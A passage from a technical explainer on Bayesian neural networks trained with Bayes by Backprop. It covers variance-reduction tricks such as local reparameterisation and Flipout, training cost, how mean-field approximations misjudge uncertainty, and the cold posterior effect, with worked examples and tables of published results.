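δ_mj = Σ_i a_mi² σ_ij²

The algorithm draws ζ_mj from N(0, 1) and sets the pre-activation to γ_mj + √δ_mj · ζ_mj. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and 0.3, and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2 has γ = 1.1 and δ = 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. A draw of ζ = 1 gives a pre-activation of 1.51. The layer described above needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. On MNIST, one pass through the training data took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when sampling separate weights for every example.

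Kingma and colleagues also measured gradient variance, using batches of 1,000 images. In their network, each weight's standard deviation was proportional to its mean, which is a restricted form of the posterior in Bayes by Backprop. The table gives the variance for the top layer.

| Source of noise | After 10 passes through the data | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One weight sample per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
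| One weight sample per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The trick gave lower gradient variance than even sampling separate weights for each example. Only one random number influences each pre-activation, whereas with sampled weights a thousand do, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to estimate. Noise remained a problem late in training, when the gradient variance was about 20 times that of a network without noise.

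The trick is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its pre-activations depend on each other, but the trick draws them independently. The trick also never draws the weights, so the KL term must be computed from a separate weight sample or with a formula. Such a formula exists for a single Gaussian prior but not for the mixture. Seligmann and colleagues used the trick with a single Gaussian prior, which they describe as today's standard choice.

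### Flipping the signs of shared noise

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, proposed a method that also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It draws one set of noise for the whole batch, then changes its signs for each example. Example m gets a random sign s_mi for each input and r_mj for each output, and its weights are

w_ij = μ_ij + σ_ij ε_ij s_mi r_mj

A Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, so flipping the sign of the noise doesn't change its distribution, and the gradient estimate remains unbiased. The pre-activation becomes

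b_mj = Σ_i a_mi μ_ij + r_mj Σ_i (a_mi s_mi) σ_ij ε_ij

Both sums use matrices that the whole batch shares, so the computer can still process all examples together. It flips the signs of the inputs, multiplies them by the shared noise, and flips the signs of the results.

Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2, and the noise on its two weights is 0.1 and −0.2. Shared noise shifts the pre-activation by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for every example with these inputs. Under Flipout, the shift is −0.3, 0.3, −0.5 or 0.5, depending on the random signs drawn for each example, and averages zero over many examples.

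With Flipout, the examples in a batch still share the size of the noise, which could leave some covariance between their gradients. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, this covariance was too small to matter. With shared noise, the gradient variance stopped falling at batch sizes between 100 and 1,000, but with Flipout it kept falling in inverse proportion to batch size up to about 8,000, the largest they tried. Local reparameterisation had even lower variance than Flipout on fully connected layers.

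Flipout needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation per update. Wen and colleagues trained two MNIST networks using Bayes by Backprop with batches of 8,192. Flipout needed about a third as many updates, so training was 1.5 times as fast. The reduction in updates should be smaller with the batches of 128 that Blundell and colleagues used, because shared noise makes up less of the variance there. That reduction may not offset the extra computation.

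### Starting values, normalisation and precision

Even when examples don't share noise, each one's own noise can be too large for training to work. The formula for δ shows how noise from many weights adds up. If a unit has 1,000 inputs equal to 1, and σ = 0.1 for every weight, its pre-activation has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01) = 3.2, which can easily exceed the signal. Kingma and colleagues found that training got stuck once the noise became very large, because the gradients were too noisy to reduce it. They therefore capped each weight's standard deviation at the absolute value of its mean.

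Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, set the initial σ to 0.0001 in their smaller networks. The unit above would then have a standard deviation of 0.003. But such a network starts out almost deterministic, so its final uncertainty depends on how much σ grows during training. They also gradually raised the weight of the KL term from 0 to 0.25, which made training more stable, but training no longer minimised F.

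Larger networks needed more preparation. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, Klein and colleagues first trained a deterministic network and used its weights as the initial means. They then ran 110 trials to find good settings for CIFAR-10. Tuning on this scale can take far more computation than the final training run.

Ovadia and colleagues also had to adapt their 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They removed batch normalisation and tuned the starting values with an automated search. They used Flipout in only one layer of each residual branch (the part of a block whose output the network adds to the block's input), so their CIFAR-10 results are for a partly Bayesian network.

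Batch normalisation rescales activations using their mean and variance. For predictions, it normally uses running averages of both, collected during training. In a Bayesian network, the activations depend on the sampled weights, so averages collected over many weight samples do not match the activations from any one sample. Recalculating the averages for every sample solves this problem but takes extra computation. Seligmann and colleagues instead used normalisation layers without running averages.

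They also found that most of their variational methods trained unstably in mixed precision, which speeds up training by using 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. They don't give a cause, but rounding is a plausible one. Near 1, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart, so adding noise of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. Local reparameterisation also uses σ², and if σ is 0.0001, σ² is 0.00000001, which this format rounds to zero.

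### Memory and training time

Ovadia and colleagues list theoretical computation and storage requirements in terms of m, the computation or storage for a whole network; d, the same for its last layer; and k, the number of weight samples or ensemble members. The last-layer version of Bayes by Backprop has distributions only for the weights in that layer.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
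|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | m | m |
| Bayes by Backprop | km | 2m |
| Bayes by Backprop, last layer only | m + (k − 1)d | m + d |
| Monte Carlo dropout | km | m |
| Deep ensemble | km | km |

With k = 5, Bayes by Backprop and an ensemble take the same computation per prediction, but the ensemble stores five numbers for each weight and Bayes by Backprop stores two. Pruning can reduce storage further. Blundell and colleagues removed 75% of the weights from an MNIST network, so even with two numbers for each remaining weight, it stores half as many numbers in total as the unpruned deterministic network. If the last layer accounts for 1% of a network's computation, sampling only that layer five times adds 4% to the computation per prediction.

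Seligmann and colleagues estimate, from theory rather than measurement, that Bayes by Backprop needs about twice as much memory during training as a deterministic network. But an ensemble needs no more memory than a single network, because its members can train one at a time.

Training time rose much more than memory. Blundell and colleagues reported that each update took about twice as long as with dropout. In the 2023 benchmark by Seligmann and colleagues, full Bayes by Backprop took 5.7 times as long as a deterministic network on PovertyMap, where networks estimate wealth from satellite images, and an estimated 5.0 times as long on CIFAR-10, for which they no longer had the exact times. On both datasets, training took more than four hours instead of 50 minutes. Last-layer versions took between 1.6 and 3.7 times as long on five other datasets. This is far more than one would expect given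 the small size of a last layer, partly because giving up mixed precision slows down every layer.

The fivefold increase in training time can be roughly broken down by cause, although Seligmann and colleagues do not do so. They drew two weight samples per update, which should about double the time. Another variational method in the same benchmark, iVON, also used two samples, without mixed precision, and took 2.8 to 3.0 times as long as a deterministic network. This suggests that the loss of mixed precision and other overheads add a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. Bayes by Backprop took 1.7 to 2 times as long as iVON, and the second matrix multiplication in local reparameterisation could explain much of that difference.

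In this setup, full Bayes by Backprop therefore took about as much compute to train as a five-member ensemble, although the Bayesian network was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a single deterministic network. Using one sample per update or a stable form of mixed precision should reduce this fivefold compute requirement. An ensemble still has a practical advantage because its members can train at the same time on separate machines.

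### How many samples a prediction needs

The Brier score shows why the first few weight samples matter most. If p is the probability that one weight sample gives to a class, and y is one for the correct class and zero otherwise, the expected squared error of an average over S samples is

(mean of p − y)² + (variance of p)/S

Suppose half the weight samples give the true class a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09. The expected squared error is 0.25 with one sample, 0.178 with five, 0.169 with ten and 0.16 with infinitely many. Five samples therefore give 80% of the possible improvement over one sample.

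On blurred CIFAR-10 images, Ovadia and colleagues found that the Brier score of Bayes by Backprop improved little beyond five samples. Ensembles likewise improved little beyond about five members, and extra samples made hardly any difference for last-layer versions. They still averaged 128 samples in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, which takes 128 passes through the network. Seligmann and colleagues used 50 samples on CIFAR-10 and 10 on their larger datasets.

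Five samples may be too few to measure epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information computed from S samples cannot exceed ln S, so it is always zero with one sample and at most 1.61 with five, although it can reach 2.30 for ten classes with enough samples. Klein and colleagues found that the average entropy of the individual predictions was stable with few samples, but mutual information needed many more, especially for images from outside the training classes.

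### Single-pass prediction and specialised hardware

Repeated passes are a particular problem on small devices. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), they prevent Bayesian networks from running on embedded hardware at all. Klein and colleagues replaced them with a single pass that calculates a mean and a variance for every activation. For a weight with mean μ_w and variance σ_w², and an input with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², the product has mean μ_w μ_x and variance

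σ_w² μ_x² + μ_w² σ_x² + σ_w² σ_x²

The method adds these up over a unit's inputs, treating the inputs as independent. After a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, it replaces the resulting distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Local reparameterisation starts from similar formulas but draws a random value at every layer, so it still needs several passes.

On embedded ARM processors, the single pass was up to 3,900 times as fast as sampling for small batches, partly because its code was compiled and tuned for those processors. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 91.2%, against 91.5% for sampling. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.959, against 0.892 for sampling, but the researchers had rescaled its variances to improve out-of-distribution detection, so the comparison favours the single pass. On CINIC-10, a harder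 dataset that includes shrunken ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped from 81.5% to 63.9%. Klein and colleagues suggest that Gaussian activations may be too crude an approximation for harder tasks.

Other researchers have built chips that generate large quantities of Gaussian random numbers, which speeds up sampling. Some experimental designs use light or resistive memory, whose physical noise can supply the randomness. Klein and colleagues consider these designs at an early stage, with little experimental testing so far.

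The single pass does not reduce the computation needed for training. Networks trained with it from the start reached only 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Klein and colleagues first trained with sampled weights and then converted the result. They did not attempt ImageNet, with its 1.2 million training images, because they considered the sampled training too computationally demanding.

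## What assuming independent weights does to uncertainty

Less noisy gradients help training reach the best mean-field approximation, but even that one treats the weights as independent. The KL divergence that training minimises becomes very large if the approximation q gives probability to weights that the true posterior almost rules out, so q tends to shrink until it fits inside the posterior. Critics often say this makes the network overconfident. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show that this account is right about the weights but incomplete for predictions. In linear models, mean-field predictions are too uncertain where the training data lie and too certain elsewhere.

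### A regression with two weights

Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and each weight has the prior N(0, 1). The training set has 50 examples, half with inputs (1, 1) and half with inputs (−1, −1). Because the two inputs are always equal, the data provide information only about the sum of the weights. A sum of 2 could come from weights of 1 and 1, or from 3 and −1.

The posterior's precision matrix, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, has 51 in both diagonal entries (1 from the prior and 50 from the data) and 50 in the other two. Inverting it gives each weight a variance of 51/101 ≈ 0.505 and the two weights a correlation of −0.98, so if w₁ is high, w₂ is almost certainly low.

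The closest mean-field Gaussian has the correct means, but gives each weight a variance of 1/51 = 0.0196, the reciprocal of that weight's diagonal entry in the precision matrix. This is the variance w₁ would have if w₂ were known. It is 26 times smaller than the exact variance of 0.505, which is the underestimation that critics describe.

Predictions depend on combinations of the weights. The table gives the variance of the prediction, without the noise, for two inputs of length 1.

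| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data: (0.71, 0.71) | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 1.98 |
| Across the data: (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |

Along the data, the exact posterior variance is small because an error in one weight cancels an error in the other. Drawing the weights independently removes this cancellation, so the mean-field variance is twice as large. Across the data, the training set provides no information, so the exact variance stays at its prior value of 1, but the mean-field variance is only 1/51. Giving each weight its correct variance of 0.505 would not help, because predictions along the data would then have 51 times the exact variance.

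### The theorems for linear models

Odgers and colleagues generalise this example to any number of weights P. The exact posterior has P perpendicular directions v_q, the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, with variances δ_q. If e_p is the axis of weight p, the mean-field variance d_p of that weight is a weighted harmonic mean of these variances:

1/d_p = Σ_q s_pq / δ_q, where s_pq = (v_q · e_p)²

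The shares s_pq add up to one. In the example, both are 0.5, so 1/d = 0.5 × 101 + 0.5 × 1 = 51. The weight's exact variance is the ordinary mean with the same shares, 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. The mean-field variance d is the harmonic mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the mean-field variance of a single weight never exceeds its exact variance.

However, a harmonic mean is never smaller than the smallest value it averages. The mean-field variance is therefore at least as large as the exact variance in the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest. If the prior is equally wide in every direction, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

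The ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the P eigenvectors, is always 1, so if the mean-field variance is too small along some eigenvectors, it must be too large along others. In the example, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02. If a model has 100 weights and the ratio is 0.5 along 99 eigenvectors, it must be 50.5 along the last one.

The main theorem concerns the average over the training inputs, where the mean-field predictive variance is never below the exact one. The proof also gives the size of the excess:

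average excess = (σ²α / N) × (sum of exact weight variances − sum of mean-field weight variances)

Here σ² is the noise variance, α is one over the prior variance and N is the number of examples. In the example, the excess is (1/50) × (1.010 − 0.039) = 0.0194. For a given dataset and prior, the more mean-field inference underestimates the variance of the weights, the more it overestimates the variance of predictions on the training inputs and on new inputs that vary in the same way. But for test inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, it underestimates the variance of predictions on average.

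The proofs assume Gaussian noise of known variance, a Gaussian prior of equal width in every direction, and an output that is linear in the weights. They cover curved functions built from fixed components, but not neural networks whose hidden layers are also trained.

### Many weights, few informed directions

The excess can be much larger than twofold when a model has many weights and the data vary in only a few directions. Suppose there are P inputs, always equal to each other, so the data inform one direction and leave the other P − 1 at the prior variance. If the training inputs have the same lengths as before, the precision along the data is still 101, and the mean-field variance is

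d = P / (101 + P − 1)

This gives a mean-field variance of 0.0196 for P = 2 and 0.911 for P = 1,024. The exact variance along the data is 0.0099 in both cases. With 1,024 weights, the variance should fall 99% from its prior value of 1, but in the mean-field approximation it falls only 9%. As P grows without limit, the mean-field variance approaches its prior value.

This limit depends on how the inputs scale. The proof in the paper's appendix requires the precision along the data, divided by P, to shrink to zero. This happens if the inputs keep a fixed length as P grows, so that each coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√P. If each coordinate keeps its size instead, as in the paper's formula for the training inputs, the precision grows with P and the mean-field variance stays at 0.0196 for an input of length 1. The exact variance falls towards zero, so the overestimate still grows, but the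 approximation continues to reflect the data.

Odgers and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted a curve with a weighted sum of fixed bumps. The exact posterior was almost the same with 16 bumps as with 1,024, but the mean-field approximation's uncertainty went from nearly correct with 16 to far too large with 1,024. On real regression data, they had to narrow the mean-field posterior to match the exact predictions near the training data, and often had to widen it to match them farther from the data.

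They also trained two neural networks on data from a sine curve, using a mean-field method called IVON. One network had 16 units per layer and the other had 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider network was much less certain in the region where it had data. That agrees with the linear theory, but they did not compare either network with its exact posterior, so it is unclear how much of the extra uncertainty was an error. In their conference slides, Odgers and colleagues call the extension to deep learning a conjecture. It is plausible because the loss of a trained network typically curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, much like the loss of the regression with many weights.

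### Missing uncertainty between clusters

For neural networks, the best-documented error is too little uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training points. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains this error with a small ReLU network, and a single unit is enough to show it. Let y = a · ReLU(x − k), which is flat up to x = k and then rises with slope a, and let the training points be (0, 0) and (1, 1).

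| Slope a | Kink k | y at x = 0 | y at x = 0.5 | y at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The top two rows fit both points and disagree only between them, which is the uncertainty a good posterior should have. But a distribution that includes both slopes and both kinks, and treats slope and kink as independent, also produces the bottom two rows, which miss the point at x = 1. Training can avoid these bad fits only by making a and k nearly certain, which removes the uncertainty between the points.

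For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that no choice of independent Gaussians can avoid this. Take two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point r on that line that is closer to the origin than either. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

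If the variance is 0.01 at both p and q, it cannot exceed 0.02 at r. A similar bound applies to some other lines. The bound holds for every mean-field Gaussian, so a different prior or a better optimiser would not remove it.

Most of the proof follows from the formula for the output variance when the first-layer weights are fixed:

Var f(x) = Σ_i Var(w_i) · ReLU(a_i(x))² + Var(b)

Here w_i is the output weight of unit i, a_i(x) is its pre-activation and b is the output bias. Each squared ReLU is a convex function of x, so it never bulges upwards between two points, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. Correlated output weights would add to the formula covariance terms, which can be negative and allow a bulge. Variation in the first-layer weights adds a part that is not convex but has similar limits.

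Foong, Burt and colleagues also ran HMC on two clusters of points, using a network with 50 hidden units. HMC's predictions were much less certain between the clusters than near them, whereas the mean-field predictions were about equally certain in both places. The missing uncertainty therefore came from the mean-field approximation, not from the network or its prior.

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) measured the consequences on a curve with 80 training points in two outer regions and two points in the middle. The 95% intervals of Bayes by Backprop contained 46% of the test points, compared with 86% for HMC and 84% for an ensemble. Its typical prediction error was nearly three times that of HMC, but its intervals were no wider on average (1.67 against 1.79).

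High test scores do not guarantee a good posterior approximation, either. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues used a simple curve with no training points in the middle. A different approximate method was far too certain in that gap, but its average prediction happened to be right, so it scored a higher log-likelihood (−0.25) than HMC (−0.42), which was appropriately uncertain.

### Gaps in real regression data

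Standard regression benchmarks rarely reveal this problem, because their test points are chosen at random from the same data as the training points. Foong, Li and colleagues therefore created "gap" splits of nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by that variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third.

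With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the mean-field network matched or beat the deterministic one on all nine ordinary splits. The gaps caused severe failures on two datasets, Energy (the heating needs of buildings) and Naval (ship engines). The table gives the average log-likelihood per test point, where higher is better, with standard errors for the gap splits.

| Method | Energy, ordinary | Energy, gap | Naval, ordinary | Naval, gap |
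|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | −1.02 | −67.8 ± 39.1 | 5.75 | −885.5 ± 187.9 |
| Mean-field | −0.75 | −42.4 ± 24.3 | 6.04 | −1,961.5 ± 447.8 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 ± 2.8 | 6.40 | −15.7 ± 4.3 |

The linearised Laplace method trains an ordinary network, fits a correlated Gaussian around the trained weights, and treats the network as linear in that region. Its use of tanh units instead of ReLU does not explain its advantage, because mean-field networks with tanh units scored −100.2 on Energy and −385.3 on Naval.

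Seligmann and colleagues found a sharper reversal on Energy. Bayes by Backprop scored −0.98 on ordinary splits, against −1.70 for the deterministic network, but −64.3 against −7.7 on gap splits. A Gaussian prediction scores roughly −64 when the true value lies 11 standard deviations from its mean. The two studies differ on which network does worse in the gap on Energy, and the error bars on the gap scores are too wide to settle it. In both studies, the mean-field network did better on the ordinary splits but failed badly in the gap, so a good score on a random test set was no evidence that it would be reliable in the gap.

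### Wide networks and unused units

Mean-field networks can also fail to fit their training data. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) considers fully connected networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh, which satisfy f(−x) = −f(x). It proves that, for regression with Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the network gets wider. The exact posterior of the same network still fits the data.

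The cause is a KL penalty that grows with width. Take one hidden layer of M tanh units, whose output is the sum of each activation times its output weight, divided by √M. Under the prior, the average output is 0. To raise it to 1, suppose training gives every output weight a mean of a and every activation a mean of b. Because the weights are independent, the average output is √M · ab. With standard Gaussian priors, moving these means adds at least M(a² + b²)/2 nats to the penalty. This minimum is smallest when a = b, where it equals √M nats, or 10 nats for 100 units and 100 nats for 10,000. The possible gain in likelihood from a fixed dataset is limited, so beyond some width, staying near the prior gives a better value of the objective.

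Correlations would remove this penalty. If the units were linear, a correlation of 1/√M between each activation and its output weight would also raise the average output to 1, and would add a total of about half a nat at any width.

Coker and colleagues observed the effect in networks trained on two points, with target values of −1 and 1. Above about 1,000 tanh units, the average prediction stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's average, which is 0. Their theorem guarantees the effect only when the width is much larger than N^(L+1), where N is the number of examples and L is the number of hidden layers. For 1,000 examples and one hidden layer, that means far more than a million units. Practical networks are far narrower, so the theorem does not prove that they ignore their data.

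The theorem also does not apply to ReLU networks. ReLU activations have a positive average under the prior, so training can raise the average output by moving only the output weights, and the penalty for moving them away from the prior does not grow with width. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a very wide ReLU network does learn. But on the two-point dataset, the wide ReLU network's predictions still looked much like the prior, and on the other datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks generally fitted worse.

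Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*. In very wide two-layer networks, the likelihood and KL terms balance only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of examples to units. This gives one reason multiplying the KL term by a factor below one often improves results.

Training can also reduce the KL term by switching units off, a problem that Trippe and Turner (2018) call over-pruning in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. Each such unit's output weight becomes nearly certain to be zero, so its incoming weights no longer affect predictions and can return to the prior. For example, under a standard Gaussian prior, an output weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL term, while incoming weights that have returned to the prior add nothing,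 however many there are.

Larger networks lose more units in this way, and smaller networks that cannot prune often perform better. Blundell and colleagues pruned differently, removing weights after training, and found that accuracy barely changed. Over-pruning also makes the learned standard deviations a poor guide to uncertainty, because the incoming weights of an unused unit have wide distributions but add no variation to the predictions.

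Restrictions other than independence also cause poor fits. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged, so the exact posterior has many equivalent peaks. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) show in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* that symmetries like this contribute to underfitting, because a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent the resulting posterior well.

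### What deep networks can represent and what training finds

The limit on uncertainty between clusters applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, a mean-field ReLU network can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region. In their construction, the second hidden layer has two units. One outputs the desired mean, and the other outputs the desired standard deviation, which is multiplied by a weight with mean 0 and variance 1. All the other weights have almost no variance, so if the second unit outputs 0.1 near the data and 2 in the gap, the predictions there have standard deviations of about 0.1 and 2.

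In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue more broadly that depth can replace correlations between weights. For example, a linear network that computes y = c(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), with independent weights c, a₁ and a₂, is equivalent to a single layer with weights ca₁ and ca₂. These are correlated because they share c, with covariance Var(c) · E(a₁) · E(a₂). With three layers, every pair of weights in the equivalent single layer can be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match almost any distribution of predictions.

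They then checked whether real posteriors become closer to mean-field with depth. They used HMC to sample the weights of networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two crescents of points, and fitted one Gaussian with correlations and one without. Leaving out the correlations lost a lot of information in shallow networks but very little in deeper ones. This comparison covers only the weights around one peak of the posterior, so it does not directly measure uncertainty in predictions. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, a Gaussian with correlations gave better test predictions than a mean-field one in networks with one hidden layer, but the mean-field one matched it in networks with two.

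Farquhar and colleagues' evidence from larger networks is less favourable to assuming independent weights than they suggest. On ImageNet, they compared two versions of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during ordinary training. One version included correlations between weights, and the other, the mean-field version, left them out. Both reached 78.6% accuracy, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.020 with correlations and 0.046 without them. Farquhar and colleagues describe the mean-field version as only marginally worse.

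Both groups acknowledge that training may not find good mean-field distributions even where they exist. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested this by training networks of different depths on their two clusters. The standard deviation of the mean-field predictions was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. In his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) reports a more favourable case, in which a three-layer network's predictions were clearly more uncertain between clusters, though still less uncertain than those from HMC.

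The missing uncertainty matters when a program chooses new training data by how uncertain its predictions are. Foong, Burt and colleagues started with five examples from Naval and 50 times added the new example with the most uncertain prediction. They compared this with adding examples at random. The table gives the test error, where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The Gaussian process in the table is the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network.

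| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

When examples were chosen by the uncertainty of a mean-field network with one hidden layer, none came from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and the network performed far worse than with randomly chosen examples. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty neither helped nor hurt. For the Gaussian process, it cut the error by about two thirds.

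Poor optimisation does not fully explain these failures. When Foong, Burt and colleagues started training from a mean-field distribution that already had the right uncertainty between clusters, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. The KL penalty is a likely reason, because the two-layer construction needs almost all its weights to be nearly certain. Each weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the penalty, so a thousand add about 4,100 nats. The training data contain no points in the gap, so the extra uncertainty there does not improve the fit to the data.

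## Whether the exact posterior predicts well

A better approximation can remove the errors of mean-field inference, but this improves predictions only if the exact posterior predicts well. Researchers have tested whether it does by using large amounts of computation to sample from the posteriors of neural networks, with conflicting results. On clean images, one group found that the posterior predicted worse than an ordinary network, while another found that it predicted better than a deep ensemble. On corrupted images, the posterior's predictions were often less accurate than an ordinary network's.

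### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Their sampler adds noise to gradient descent, so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. Each run passed through the training data 1,500 times and saved 27 sets of weights, whose predictions they averaged. They repeated this at different values of a temperature T, which changes the posterior to

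p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has temperature T = 1. A lower temperature gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around the weights with the highest posterior density. At T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times in the likelihood. As T approaches zero, only the MAP weights remain.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than a single ordinary network's. Accuracy and NLL improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and were still better than the ordinary network's at T = 0.0001. Lowering T also improved the Brier score and ECE. A second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, did best when T was between about 0.01 and 0.2.

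If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, the posterior at T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. A gain from cooling therefore points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling. Wenzel and colleagues found no serious fault in their sampler. On small networks with artificial data, where T = 1 is best by construction, the sampler agreed closely with HMC and did best at T = 1. A shortage of samples could not explain the effect either. Wenzel and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many samples at T = 1 would give an NLL of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than the cold posteriors.

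In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1. They asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior predicts poorly. The question matters for Bayes by Backprop because the method trains its approximation to match the posterior at T = 1.

### Cooling the posterior and down-weighting the KL term

People who train with Bayes by Backprop usually sharpen the posterior in a different way. They multiply the KL term by a factor λ below one:

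F_λ = λ · KL[q(w|θ) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)]

Wenzel and colleagues list earlier variational studies that multiply the KL term by a factor λ, with values from 0.00001 to 0.5. Dividing the objective F_λ by λ does not move its minimum, but it gives the KL term a weight of 1 and multiplies the log-likelihood by 1/λ. Down-weighting the KL term therefore raises the likelihood to the power 1/λ and leaves the prior unchanged, whereas cooling raises both to the power 1/T.

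The one-weight model y = wx shows the difference. As before, the noise variance is 1, the prior is N(0, 1) and the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1.

| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| KL term multiplied by 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

Cooling narrows the distribution around the same mean. Down-weighting the KL term also moves the mean towards 1, the value that fits the observation best, so it can help a network that underfits its training data. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that, in regression, multiplying the KL term by 0.1 gives the exact posterior of a model with a tenth of the noise variance. It also proves, for a simple linear case of the theorem by Coker and colleagues, that with the KL term at full weight, every hidden unit becomes inactive once the network is wide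 enough. Down-weighting the KL term works against this by giving the data more influence.

With a Gaussian prior, adjusting the prior's width makes the two procedures equivalent. In the example, multiplying the KL term by 0.1 and reducing the prior variance to 0.1 gives the cold posterior's mean of 0.5 and variance of 0.05. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the choice between them makes little practical difference if the experimenter also searches over prior widths. If the prior is fixed, results for λ and T are not interchangeable.

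### Data augmentation and curated labels

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, a common technique called data augmentation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran the same code with and without augmentation. They tried both batch normalisation and filter response normalisation, which processes each image separately from the rest of its batch.

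| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation and lowered it without augmentation. A likely reason is that augmentation shows the network many versions of each photograph, while the likelihood counts each photograph only once. Cooling raises that count. The right count is unclear, because the versions together contain more information than a single photograph but less than the same number of independent photographs.

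Data augmentation cannot be the whole explanation for the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* cites a 2022 finding by Nabarro and colleagues that the effect can persist even when the likelihood properly accounts for augmentation. The IMDB network, which used no augmentation, is weaker evidence because Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran the released code and got an accuracy of 85.5% at T = 1 instead of the reported 81%.

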